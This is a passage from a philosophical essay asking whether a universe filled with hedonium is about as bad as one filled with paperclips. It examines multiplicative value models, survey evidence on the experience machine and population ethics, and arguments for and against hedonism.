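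These numbers follow from the assumption that values multiply, so they can't be evidence for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill support the assumption with comparisons to wealth and wellbeing. Individual wealth is distributed roughly as it would be if it were the product of many factors, and people who do well on every factor end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. Wellbeing may be similar. Someone with good health, good relationships and plenty of money who suffers chronic pain or severe depression is one problem away from the best life available today, but their wellbeing may be closer to that of an average life.

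Neither comparison establishes premise 3. Talent, luck and family money are causes of a fortune. They may multiply each other's effect on a bank balance, but that doesn't tell us how friendship and pleasure combine in the life of someone who has both. The person in chronic pain is a better example because it concerns wellbeing itself, but the problem there is that something bad is present, whereas hedonium only lacks something good. An average life is also worth living. If losing one factor takes a person from an excellent life to an average one, the factors can't fully replace each other, as at ρ = ½, but losing one doesn't reduce the life's value to zero.

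The model's result also depends heavily on where each scale starts. Suppose each of the five factors can fall only to 0.5, so that lacking autonomy, say, or diversity halves a future's value. Hedonium, which scores 1 for happiness and 0.5 for the other four, would then be worth one sixteenth of the ideal. That is a severe loss, but it leaves far more value than paperclips have. A lack of diversity makes a future worthless only if the diversity scale starts at zero, which is the point in dispute.

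The average value also depends on whether the factors are independent. If every future scored the same on all five, the average would be one sixth, more than five times as high as with independent factors. With a hundred independent factors, it would be less than one part in a million trillion trillion. Almost every future, including varied and friendly ones, would then be nearly worthless compared with the best, because each would be bound to score badly on at least one factor. Hedonium would score badly for the same reason, so the model would give no reason to single it out.

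Multiplication counts against hedonium only if the factors include something hedonium lacks. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that total utilitarianism also multiplies the number of beings by how well off they are, so a vast future full of the wrong kind of being can be worth almost nothing. Hedonium scores very high on that measure. They describe a future full of "happiness machines", blissful but without meaningful autonomy or growth. On a theory that counts knowledge, friendship and beauty as goods, they write, one might regard this future as losing almost everything of value. But if only conscious experience matters, a civilization of striving, achievement and friendship could be a tremendous waste of resources that might have gone to happiness machines. Their model doesn't settle which of these futures would be the mistake.

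### A tiny share of the best future

Moorhouse and MacAskill assign extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, and define the values in between by gambles. The best future is more than twice as good as another future if and only if a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than having the other future for certain. A value of 0.001 therefore measures how a future compares with the best one, not whether it is pleasant or worth having.

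A future can have "almost no value" compared with the best feasible one and still be wonderful for the people in it. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy. They are free to do nearly anything that doesn't harm others, science advances, war has ended and the Earth is a natural paradise. Suppose value is linear, so that twice the resources, used equally well, are worth twice as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill count 20 billion galaxies within reach, several times the estimate in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would then achieve only one twenty-billionth of the best feasible future's value, and the common-sense utopia would achieve far less because it stays within our solar system.

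By that standard, the common-sense utopia is about as bad as paperclips and, on nearly any figures, worse than hedonium. If hedonium in every galaxy is worth one twenty-thousandth of the best future, as it is when ρ = 1/10, it is worth a million times as much as the ideal Milky Way. So anyone who condemns hedonium because it achieves a tiny share of what was possible must condemn a happy, free solar system more strongly, which few people want to do. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves say that many futures that fall far short of the best would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms".

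One response is to deny that value is linear. Linear views lead people to accept strange gambles, such as giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. Someone who refuses that gamble may think that the value of a future has an upper limit and that a single flourishing star system already reaches at least half of it.

But under a limit of this kind, a large amount of hedonium can be worth almost as much as the best possible future. Suppose a future that contains the equivalent of *S* ideal star systems is worth *S*/(*S* + 1). The common-sense utopia has an *S* of 1 and is worth 0.5. Now suppose hedonium fills just one galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and each of its star systems counts for only one twenty-thousandth of an ideal one. The galaxy is then equivalent to five million ideal systems and is worth 0.9999998.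 As Moorhouse and MacAskill observe, on a bounded view, scale can compensate for using resources inefficiently.

They think most bounded views are demanding for another reason. If such a view counts good and bad things separately, each up to its own limit, the good things soon reach their limit, and the value of the future then depends on avoiding bad things. A civilization that filled every reachable star system with flourishing lives could still achieve less than half of the possible value if it contained one star system's worth of bad things. Hedonium would avoid this loss more easily than any society of free people, because nobody in it suffers.

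A pluralist can avoid these results by adopting the saturation view, which separately limits how much value each type of experience can add. Premise 3 might then be true in its relative sense. But hedonium would still be worth more than paperclips, because the limit for its one type of experience is above zero.

### Hedonium or an empty universe

People who reject hedonium compare it with the best future more often than they say whether it is better than nothing, which is a separate question. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a tragedy relative to what could have existed, but they don't rank it against an empty universe.

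In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), Soares had already published a scale of outcomes that comes closer to an answer. The scale runs from futures that realize at least 95 percent of their potential value down to futures worse than an empty universe. In between, he places two kinds of "meh" outcome, neither of them worse than an empty universe. One contains a lot of conscious experience, such as a universe tiled with mildly contented rats. The other contains little or none, such as a universe tiled with tiny molecular shapes, the usual stand-in for paperclips. Hedonium would seem to belong with the rats, or above them if its bliss is intense. The scale therefore puts hedonium and paperclips similarly far from the future Soares hopes for, but in separate categories because only hedonium involves conscious experience.

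In a thought experiment from the LessWrong post *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, all life in the universe is about to die, and you can choose whether a sapient AI that makes paperclips survives. The writer would save the AI, mainly because paperclips are a human invention and would serve as a memorial to humanity. He'd also prefer the AI to a population of trilobites, which are extinct sea creatures, but probably not to one of australopithecines, early relatives of humans.

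Commenters on the post disagree. One thinks the AI's existence would be better than nothing because it has desires it can satisfy, learns, and achieves things in science and engineering, though it would be far from the best use of the same resources. Another thinks it would be worse than nothing because it might run simulations of its ancestors or stop intelligent life from arising elsewhere. A third finds a life spent obsessing about paperclips as repugnant as the life of a cow that wants to be eaten. Many of the answers depend on whether life could evolve again, so several commenters ask for a comparison with a universe that will stay sterile.

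Their arguments only partly carry over to hedonium. A comment on LessWrong's rerun of *Value is Fragile* points out that a paperclip maximizer tiles the universe with paperclips, not with paperclip maximizers. Someone who would save the sapient AI for its science and engineering might rank it above hedonium, where nobody achieves anything. But someone who values pleasure at all has a direct reason to prefer hedonium to a sterile universe, without appealing to memorials or engineering. *What would it look like for AI to go extremely well?* includes tiling a large chunk of the future with hedonium on its wish list, with a question mark, alongside amazing and rich lives for everyone and the strongest kinds of social bonds. The writer evidently treats bliss as one good among others, which could be worth having even where the others are absent.

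Another reply to the paperclipper post suggests a reason to give hedonium no value at all. The commenter is tempted to let the AI die, because otherwise someone will argue that a very large number of paperclippers is worth more than a small number of humans, which he doesn't believe. The same argument applies to hedonium if it has even a tiny positive value, because there could be so much of it. Calling hedonium worthless blocks the argument, but it also means accepting that it wouldn't matter whether a universe held endless joy or nothing.

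The same commenter suggests a way to avoid that problem. He thinks he may value beautiful things that nobody will ever see, but only when nothing else is at stake, and the flourishing of living beings always comes first. Philosophers call this a lexical priority, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. One could likewise rank bliss by itself below every life that also has friendship or knowledge. Hedonium would then be better than an empty universe, and more of it would be better still, but no amount would outweigh one good human life.

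Moorhouse and MacAskill's method requires hedonium's value to be a number between 0 and 1, which isn't possible on this ranking. They assume that if one future is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the first and the third is exactly as good as the second. With a lexical priority, there is no such gamble. Someone who ranks futures this way would choose hedonium over paperclips, but would give up hedonium for any chance of a future with friends in it, even if that chance were one in a trillion and the result would otherwise be paperclips.

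## Do most people in fact reject such futures?

Nearly all the opinions about hedonium reported so far come from philosophers, alignment researchers and people who comment on their blogs. But the charge that hedonium is about as bad as paperclips by most human values is partly a claim about what people in general want. Surveys and experiments could support or undermine that claim, whatever popular opinion shows about value itself.

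### What "most human values" could mean

"Most human values" can mean most of the values people hold or the values of most people. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, says that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and he illustrates this with a sum whose components are numbered up to 245. If pleasure is one component, a universe of pure pleasure fails by the other 244. In that sense it would be bad by most human values, even for someone who cared more about pleasure than about everything else combined. The charge needs the second meaning, that most people would put hedonium close to paperclips after weighing everything they care about.

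Whether people reject such futures also depends on what you ask them. A woman who hears about hedonium may immediately say it sounds horrible, perhaps because she pictures rows of people on drips. If you ask whether she would exchange her own life for one of pure pleasure, she may refuse because of her children. But if you ask which of two distant universes is better, she might pick the blissful one, just as someone who would hate to live in a monastery can be glad that monasteries exist. She might also change any of these answers if she knew more and thought for longer.

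Yudkowsky's essay is about that last possibility. Its title refers to the goal he proposed for a superintelligence: to do what humanity would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. He explains this with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, but Yudkowsky thinks we can still say that he wouldn't want an AI to tile the solar system with paperclips. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes in this way and act where they agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent, so this isn't a majority vote.

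Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later version of the proposal. After extrapolation, nearly all humans might want not to be turned into paperclips but might never agree on the best pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the first outcome and not intervene in the choice of toppings. Most people would presumably also object to being turned into hedonium. It is less clear what they would want done with unused galaxies, and they might still disagree about that after extrapolation.

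Yudkowsky's method of extrapolating humanity's wishes doesn't rule out hedonism. He writes that the extrapolation would produce any chain of moral reasoning that would persuade every human who heard it with an open mind. So if classical utilitarians could convince everyone who fully understood their arguments, humanity's extrapolated wish would be for hedonium. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any single moral theory to persuade everyone in this way.

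Arbital adds that an AI can't simply predict what people will think in a thousand years and treat that as progress, because by then everyone might have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while modifying their own brains. Only some changes of mind should count, such as those that come from learning facts or considering more arguments. This seems right, but it is hard to apply to pleasure. A hedonist can say that people who have never felt extreme bliss lack the most relevant fact about it. Letting them feel it might inform them, or it might just change what they want, and anyone using this method needs a way to tell which has happened.

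If "human values" means the values people would hold on reflection, the charge is a prediction that no survey can confirm, because nobody can carry out the extrapolation. Researchers can at most find out what people say now and whether a little more thought changes it.

### Refusing the machine

The best-studied question in this area is whether people would enter Nozick's experience machine, a tank that gives you any experiences you like. Most people say no. According to *The Experience Machine*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 84 percent of participants in a study by the philosopher Dan Weijers were averse to plugging in, as were 71 percent in a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018).

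Philosophers give much the same answer. In 2020 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed 1,785 of them. Its *Survey Results* show that about 77 percent said they would not enter and 13 percent said they would. The historian Richard Carrier objects that these figures are largely useless because the survey didn't ask for reasons, which were what Nozick wanted to know. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good might still refuse because she doubts that the machine would work.

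Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested one possible reason, status quo bias, a preference for things as they are just because they are already that way. He reversed Nozick's question by asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they were already living in an experience machine and could now leave. If people refuse the machine because they want contact with reality, nearly all of these students should have wanted to leave. But when De Brigard gave no information about their real lives, only 54 percent did, as The Chronicle of Higher Education reported. The figure was 13 percent among students told that they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50 percent among those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

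De Brigard concluded that people care about the life they have been living, whether or not it is real, but his groups were small. If he divided the students evenly, 13 of 24 wanted to leave when told nothing about their real lives, and 12 of 24 when told they were rich artists in real life.

The students also had a reason to stay that isn't a bias, because leaving the machine means losing everyone they have ever known. A father who stays for the daughter he remembers raising isn't just reluctant to change, even if she is part of the program. His choice is a problem for Nozick, because the father prefers an illusion to reality. But it doesn't support hedonism either, since he would presumably stay even if life in Monaco felt better. De Brigard's results weaken the claim that most people put reality first, but they don't show that most people put pleasure first.

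De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that bias explains why people reject the machine, and adds that they may also avoid it because they dislike risk. He also points to virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because much of what people do there is meet real people.

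In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) argued that the reversed scenarios were biased too, and tried to write a relatively unbiased one. Participants chose between a machine and reality for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in each, so neither option was the status quo. Nearly all the stranger's best experiences had happened in the machine. Weijers told participants to ignore the effects on the stranger's family and friends, and to assume that the machine always worked. About 55 percent chose the machine.

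That is far more than the 16 percent who didn't reject Nozick's machine for themselves. But the new scenario changed who was choosing, the stranger's past and the importance of his family, so we can't attribute the whole difference to status quo bias. Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which how well a life goes depends only on how it feels. That conclusion is fair, but we still need to explain why 45 percent chose reality. They had nothing familiar to protect, and they knew that the machine had given the stranger most of his happiness. Some may have been unable to believe that any machine always works, but this seems unlikely to explain all of their choices.

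The encyclopedia entry discusses such failures of imagination, in which people don't accept the terms of the thought experiment. Someone might refuse to enter Nozick's machine because it would make them forget that they had entered it, or because they think it wrong to abandon people who depend on them. Neither reason is a judgement about whether pleasure is the only thing that makes a life go well.

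Hindriks and Douven studied how much the machine itself puts people off. They found that 29 percent of people accepted the machine, while about 53 percent were willing to take an experience pill, which is less invasive and disruptive. A large majority would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. So people seem to dislike tanks and electrodes regardless of their view of pleasure. Yudkowsky, who told Greg Stock that he would never take a pill for the joy of scientific discovery, may be in a minority.

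Guido Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports evidence against the claim that philosophers are better than the public at ignoring irrelevant details, which would be a reason to give their 77 percent more weight. Löhr also notes that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Researchers have taken this inconsistency as a sign of bias, but people may also be saying what they want for themselves in the first case and what would make someone's life go best in the second.

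Whether people would enter Nozick's experience machine doesn't directly show what they would think of hedonium. The machine offers what feels like a full human life, with friends and achievements, and people who accept it may do so for those experiences. They could find a circuit that feels only pleasure as bleak as Nozick would. Some people refuse the machine because they don't want to be deceived, but that objection doesn't apply to hedonium, which involves no deception.

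### Very large numbers of happy people

The machine experiments concern one life at a time. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge whole populations. They ran nine online experiments with 5,776 participants, most of them Americans. They deliberately asked only about happiness and suffering, and they note that many people also value things such as knowledge, beauty and complexity.

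One of these experiments bears on whether hedonium is better than nothing. Participants imagined adding one person either to an empty world or to a world of 10 billion people whose lives felt neither good nor bad. They rated the result from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The average rating for adding a very happy person was 5.64 for the empty world and 4.74 for the populated one. Fewer than 2 percent said the question made no sense to them or they didn't know.

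People think that an empty world gets better when it gains one happy person. That person would be completely alone, but participants had been thinking about human lives full of joy, and probably few of them considered the loneliness. The result counts against the view that happiness adds nothing to an empty universe, but it doesn't show that people would say the same of a tiny mind with no life at all.

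In another experiment, participants compared pairs of civilizations that would last for millions of years and in which everyone led a life "filled with bliss and joy". One civilization in each pair was ten times as large as the other, and a rating of 7 meant a strong preference for the larger one. The average was 5.12 when the choice was between 1,000 and 10,000 people, and 4.33 between 1 million and 10 million. Between 1 billion and 10 billion it was 3.71, a slight preference for the smaller civilization. A classical utilitarian would choose the larger one every time. When participants named the ideal size for a happy civilization, the median answer was 1.5 million people.

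Some participants worried about overcrowding, although they were told that the civilizations had several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources. The preference for larger populations also declined when everyone's life was exactly neutral, with ratings of 4.65, 3.98 and 3.48. So people may dislike very large populations in general, rather than lose interest in bliss. Even so, these answers don't suggest that the public would find a few billion galaxies of bliss billions of times as good as one.

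Many people also seem to care about a population's average happiness, not just the total. Caviola and colleagues used a scale from −100 for the worst suffering imaginable to +100 for the greatest bliss. Participants clearly preferred a population of 4,000 people at +60 to one of 6,000 at +40, though both contain 240,000 units of happiness. Only about a third of those who judged happy populations calculated that total correctly, but people who got all the arithmetic right showed the same preference. This preference would count against hedonium made of a vast number of mildly pleased minds, which Knutsson thinks could be the most efficient kind, but not against ecstatic hedonium.

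In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues asked participants to compare two civilizations. One always had 1,000 people at +100. The other had more people who were less happy, but much more happiness in total. The researchers told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to "think long and hard". Participants answered on a scale from 1 (the thousand people are definitely better) to 7 (the larger civilization is definitely better), with 4 meaning that the two are equally good.

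| Larger civilization | Its total happiness, compared with the thousand | Gut reaction | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Increasing the larger civilization from 1 million to 1 billion people at +50 hardly changed the average ratings. Participants seem to have cared much more about how happy each person was than about how many people there were. This is evidence against the idea that most people would accept hedonium because there could be so much of it.

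Reflection moved every average response toward the larger total. A utilitarian could take this as a small sign that people's considered values are closer to classical utilitarianism than their first reactions are. But thinking longer may mainly have helped people with the multiplication. Caviola and colleagues expected the effect because comparing averages means reading two numbers, while comparing totals means multiplying first. A few minutes of thought in a survey that paid 45 cents is also very different from Yudkowsky's extrapolation. Even the participants who thought hard leaned toward a thousand blissful people over a billion fairly happy ones.

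The experiments on suffering are more favourable to hedonium. In one, participants accepted that the happiness and unhappiness in a population were equally intense, but on average they still said that about 62 percent of people had to be happy for the population to be better than nothing, though the most common answer was 51 percent. People who weigh suffering this heavily should deduct more than a classical utilitarian would from any future that contains some misery, but they would deduct nothing from hedonium because it contains none.

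There are reasons to be cautious about all these numbers. In the experiment on reflection, 159 of 622 participants were excluded from the analysis because they misunderstood the happiness scale. Most of them thought zero meant extreme unhappiness. David Reinstein of The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, summed up two experts' reviews by calling the work a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be reasonably confident about what the general population thinks. One reviewer raised concerns that might make any such study less meaningful.

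### What people want from the future

Recent surveys about AI are much larger, but they mostly ask about the next few years. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* describes a study published in March 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude. An AI interviewer asked 80,508 people in 159 countries what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. In November and December 2025, Anthropic also surveyed a nationally representative sample of 51,993 Americans about their attitudes to AI (Anthropic, 2026). Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports what 1,041 people in 64 countries want from the wealth AI creates.

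A poll of American adults from October 2025 is a little more relevant to the long-term future. The Future of Life Institute, in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, found that 37 percent were concerned that AI could end the human race. Those who supported developing advanced AI mainly hoped that it would solve major social and scientific problems and create abundance. These answers suggest that people want useful machines and want to avoid extinction, but they don't show how people would rank a universe of bliss without humans against an empty one.

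The most relevant question comes from an older survey. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) asked what a future civilization should strive for, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and which of twelve scenarios from his book *Life 3.0* people preferred. The survey had received 14,866 responses when he published it. But anyone could take it, and it accompanied the book, so its respondents were probably far more interested in AI than most people. Anyone who answered that civilization should aim at happiness might also have been thinking of happy people rather than hedonium.

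None of these surveys covers hedonium, and it seems no other published survey does either. The claim that most people would find it about as bad as paperclips is therefore untested, even for their first reactions.

A more careful version of the experience machine wouldn't test it either. De Brigard, Weijers, and Hindriks and Douven studied which life people would choose for themselves or for one other person, and Caviola and colleagues studied how people add up the happiness of human beings. Someone can refuse to enter the machine and still be glad that other minds feel bliss in a distant galaxy. A researcher could measure how much people value that bliss by offering a choice between hedonium for certain and a gamble that yields the best future the participant can imagine if it succeeds and paperclips if it fails. Two people who would both refuse Nozick's machine might answer differently.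 One who would take the gamble at a one-in-a-thousand chance of success agrees with the charge, while one who wouldn't take it until the chance reached one half thinks hedonium is worth half as much as the best future.

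## Why do classical utilitarians say pleasure is unlike paperclips?

Even if a survey found that nearly everyone, after careful thought, rated hedonium as low as paperclips, a classical utilitarian could still say they were wrong, as most people once were about slavery. But an admirer of paperclips could defend paperclips the same way. So the utilitarian needs to explain why it is more plausible that we have all undervalued pleasure than that we have all undervalued paperclips.

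### Knowing pleasure by feeling it

One answer is that we know pleasure is good because we feel it, whereas there is nothing it feels like to be a paperclip. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, relies on what he calls phenomenal introspection, which means attending to an experience and noticing what it is like. When you look at a lemon, you can notice that your experience of yellow is bright. Sinhababu thinks that when you enjoy something, you can notice in the same way that the experience is good. He writes that when he occasionally doubts whether pleasure is good, he eats or drinks something that tastes pleasant and becomes convinced again.

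Introspection only reveals what experiences are like, so it can't show that promises matter or that a statue is worth preserving. But Sinhababu thinks we can extend its results to other people. If someone else had exactly your experience of yellow, theirs would be bright too, and if they had exactly your pleasure, theirs would be just as good. The argument therefore supports promoting everyone's pleasure, not only your own.

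Most pluralists already agree that pleasure is good. To reach hedonism, Sinhababu also has to discredit our other moral beliefs, and he begins with how deeply people have disagreed about morality. Near the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor part of a happy ending. When two people contradict each other about an objective question, at least one of them is wrong, so widespread disagreement means widespread error. Sinhababu thinks you should infer that your own moral beliefs are full of errors because other people's are, just as you infer that you have an appendix because other people do. He would keep only the moral beliefs that come from a process we have separate grounds to trust.

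Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, puts this in terms of probability. If 954 of the 1,000 beliefs a process has produced are true, and all we know about a belief is that it came from that process, it has a 95.4 percent chance of being true. Introspection has a good record on non-moral questions, such as whether a sound seems loud. Sinhababu thinks this entitles us to trust it about pleasure, just as Galileo could trust his telescope about Jupiter because it worked on distant things on Earth. Our intuitions about freedom and achievement have no comparable record, so he concludes that pleasure is "probably the only good thing". He recommends doubting other goods rather than denying them, so hedonium could still lack something valuable.

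Carlsmith objects in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* that "pleasure feels good" can mean either that pleasure has a certain feel or that it is worth promoting. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, can accept the description of how pleasure feels and still deny that anyone has a reason to promote it. The comparison with the lemon hides this ambiguity because brightness is part of how yellow looks.

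Carlsmith thinks the problem arises whatever goodness is. If goodness is something beyond the natural world that happens to accompany pleasure, introspection can't tell us where it is, because our experiences and beliefs would be exactly the same if it accompanied eating bricks instead. If goodness is a natural property, perhaps pleasure itself, someone still has to show that the word "good" refers to that property, and feeling pleasure doesn't show that.

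He illustrates the difficulty with Phoebe, a physicist who has signed a public declaration forbidding anyone to put her in an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan, a hedonist, drugs her and puts her in one anyway. Wendell, another neighbour, sees this and feels strongly that Allan has wronged her by overriding her refusal. Wendell also feels that the pleasure of his hot bath is good. Hedonists want him to keep the second intuition and drop the first, because he experiences the bath directly. Wendell can agree that he does and still ask why direct experience makes him a better judge of the bath's value than of what happened to Phoebe.

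### Goodness by definition

Sharon Hewitt Rawlette tries to close this gap by defining intrinsic goodness as a felt quality. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, a summary of her book *The Feeling of Value* (2016), she imagines a scientist listing every quality found in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette infers that these words both describe an experience and evaluate it. She thinks that if we had never felt pleasure or pain, we would have no idea what it meant for something to be good or bad in itself.

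G. E. Moore's "open question" argument is the classic objection to definitions like this. "Is pleasure good?" seems to be a real question, while "Is pleasure pleasant?" doesn't, so "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same thing. Rawlette replies that the first question seems open only because "good" has several senses, and a pleasure can have bad effects or be bad all things considered. But if someone sincerely said that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way, we would suspect that they meant something else by "pleasant". She accepts that a torturer's pleasure is as good in itself as an equal pleasure in nursing an injured bird, although the disposition to enjoy torture is terrible for everyone else.

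Rawlette's test doesn't show that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, as a hedonist must. It may be incoherent to say that pleasure is in no way good, just as it is incoherent to say that a scarlet coat is in no way red. But other things could be good too, just as crimson coats are also red, and "friendship is good in itself" doesn't sound incoherent even to people who think it is false. Carlsmith makes a related point, that Rawlette's argument depends almost entirely on her definition. Once you accept the definition, you are directly aware of pleasure's goodness, because that now just means being aware that pleasure is pleasant.

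Rawlette has doubts of her own. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things that intrinsically matter*, she says she feels strongly drawn to the idea that truly caring for another person has value beyond the pleasure it brings either of them. She suspects this is only a strong preference, natural in a species as social as ours. But on her view "good in itself" means having a certain felt quality, so her doubt would have to be a confusion about what the words mean. People do get confused in that way, but that doesn't seem to be what troubles her.

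Sinhababu's second argument for hedonism doesn't rely on introspection in the same way. He defines the good as whatever should please every possible being that has feelings such as hope and horror and treats those feelings as representing the world. By "should" he means accuracy, as when someone looking at a triangle should see a triangle. Different beings enjoy very different things, but he argues that pleasure could accurately represent other pleasure for all of them, because one thing can represent another by being like it, as a quotation represents the words it repeats. An AI's delight in paperclips would therefore misrepresent them as good, though the delight itself would be good.

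This would be a deep difference between pleasure and paperclips, but the step about likeness is hard to accept. A father delighted that his daughter has recovered from an illness seems to be responding to her recovery. It would be odd to say that his delight is accurate only insofar as the recovery contains feelings like his own. The argument also doesn't apply to a paperclip maximizer without feelings, because it wouldn't misperceive anything.

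Even if one of these arguments worked, the case for hedonium would still need a rule for adding pleasures together. Feeling one pleasure can't show anyone that a trillion minds in bliss are a trillion times as good as one. Sinhababu considers it a conceptual truth that a state of affairs is better, other things being equal, insofar as it contains more goodness. But philosophers disagree about whether copies of an experience keep adding value at the same rate, and anyone impressed by his argument from disagreement should be wary of relying on any answer.

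Carlsmith grants that we are unusually convinced that pleasure is good, and even more convinced that pain is bad. People have no such conviction about paperclips. This difference is a good reason to prefer hedonium to paperclips, but not to prefer hedonium to a world that has both pleasure and friendship.

### What evolution explains

Another reply is that we shouldn't trust the values that count against hedonium, because we know where they came from. Yudkowsky himself explains their origin in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Natural selection favours genes only for making more copies of themselves. But until recently no animal could understand genetic fitness, so animals couldn't evolve to pursue it as a goal. Instead they evolved to find certain things rewarding because those things used to lead to offspring, such as eating sugar and fat, having sex, forming alliances and discovering important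 truths. When our ancestors became able to plan ahead, they planned to get more of these rewards, which is why people invented birth control. Yudkowsky writes that evolution's one goal splintered into "a thousand shards of desire", among them our tastes for novelty, complexity and challenge.

A hedonist can use this history against him. If restless people found more food and left more descendants, we would prize novelty whether or not it had any value of its own. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, one that explains a belief by causes that would have produced it even if it were false. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce have used such arguments against objective morality in general. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), use them more selectively, against moral judgements that favour ourselves and our relatives, while defending impartial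 concern for everyone. Sinhababu exempts only the belief that pleasure is good and whatever follows from it.

But pleasure has the same history. Evolution made apples taste good so that animals would seek them out, and an animal built to seek pleasure would presumably think pleasure was good, whether or not it was.

Sinhababu replies that evolution made us good at knowing what we are experiencing. A creature that was often wrong about its own experiences would also be wrong about its surroundings, and would probably die young. He regards the belief that pleasure is good as a by-product of this generally accurate ability. Knowing the moral truth, by contrast, had no obvious use for survival. In a society that approved of slaughtering its neighbours, someone who shared the error might have fared better than someone who recognised it. A hedonist can add that evolution only determined which things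 please us, so if it had made gravel delicious, the pleasure of eating gravel would have been as good as any other.

This reply explains why we can tell pleasure from pain, but not why we should be right about whether pleasure matters. Knowing that its foot hurts helps a creature, but as long as it pulls the foot away, it gains nothing more from knowing whether the pain is objectively bad. The comparison with Galileo also fails here, because we have no separate way to check introspective judgments about value. Anyone could check a telescope by looking at a distant ship and waiting for it to come into port, and later astronomers with better instruments could check what Galileo saw.

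Street goes further and claims that pain's badness depends on our attitude to it. She defines pain as a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes as a reason to make that sensation stop. Rawlette responds by citing patients who, after taking morphine or having a lobotomy, still feel the sensation of an injury but no longer find it bad. Street can say that these patients have lost the inclination to avoid the sensation. Rawlette thinks they have lost a felt quality, partly because newborn babies seem to suffer before they can plan to avoid anything, and partly because people sometimes pull away by reflex without feeling pain.

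Rawlette also describes how Paul Brand tried to protect leprosy patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. He made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned the patients when they were harming themselves, but the patients carried on. So Brand's team tried a system that caused real pain in a part of the body that could still feel, and the patients switched it off. She concludes that the brain has to represent danger by something that is itself bad.

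Brand's experience is good evidence that a warning must hurt for people to act on it, but a debunker would expect that too. A signal that makes us desperate to stop it will also make us believe that it ought to stop, even if there were no objective fact about what ought to stop.

Debunking arguments only work against people who claim that their values match some standard independent of the human mind. Yudkowsky doesn't claim this. He grants that our taste for novelty came from evolution and asks, "So what?" He also points out that evolution's goal gives us no reason to fill the galaxies with maximally efficient replicators. This is a fair answer from his position, but a realist can't give it, whether they value only pleasure or many things. The argument may therefore lead pluralists who believe in objective value toward hedonism, or toward doubting objective value altogether, but it gives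 Yudkowsky no reason to change his view.

### Would real value be simple?

Whether value is objective or depends on humans may also affect how complicated we should expect it to be. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, whom others address as Toby and who is apparently the philosopher Toby Ord, noticed that moral realists, who believe there are objective moral facts, tend to think value is simple, while anti-realists tend to think it is complex. If value is fundamental, the usual preference for simple theories suggests that it will be simple. If it depends on what human beings are like, it can be as complicated as we are without making our picture of the universe any more complicated.

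Without arguing for hedonism, the commenter complained that many LessWrong writers gave almost no probability to realism and simple value, although 56.3 percent of philosophers in an earlier PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned toward realism and only 27.7 percent toward anti-realism. He thought even experts should have between 30 and 70 percent confidence in either view.

Another commenter found that realism's lead was much smaller among specialists in the subject, at 42.5 to 38.2 percent, and that 87 percent of philosophers of religion were realists. He suspected that much of the support for realism came from religious belief. A third commenter said he was so confident in anti-realism that the survey lowered his opinion of philosophers. He couldn't see what the question was about if the world would look exactly the same whether murder was intrinsically right or wrong.

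Suppose someone thinks realism has a 40 percent chance of being true and that, if it is true, there is a 25 percent chance that pleasure is the only good. That person should be at least 10 percent confident in hedonism. This is far too high to dismiss, but it would be a weak basis for claiming that hedonium is the best possible future.

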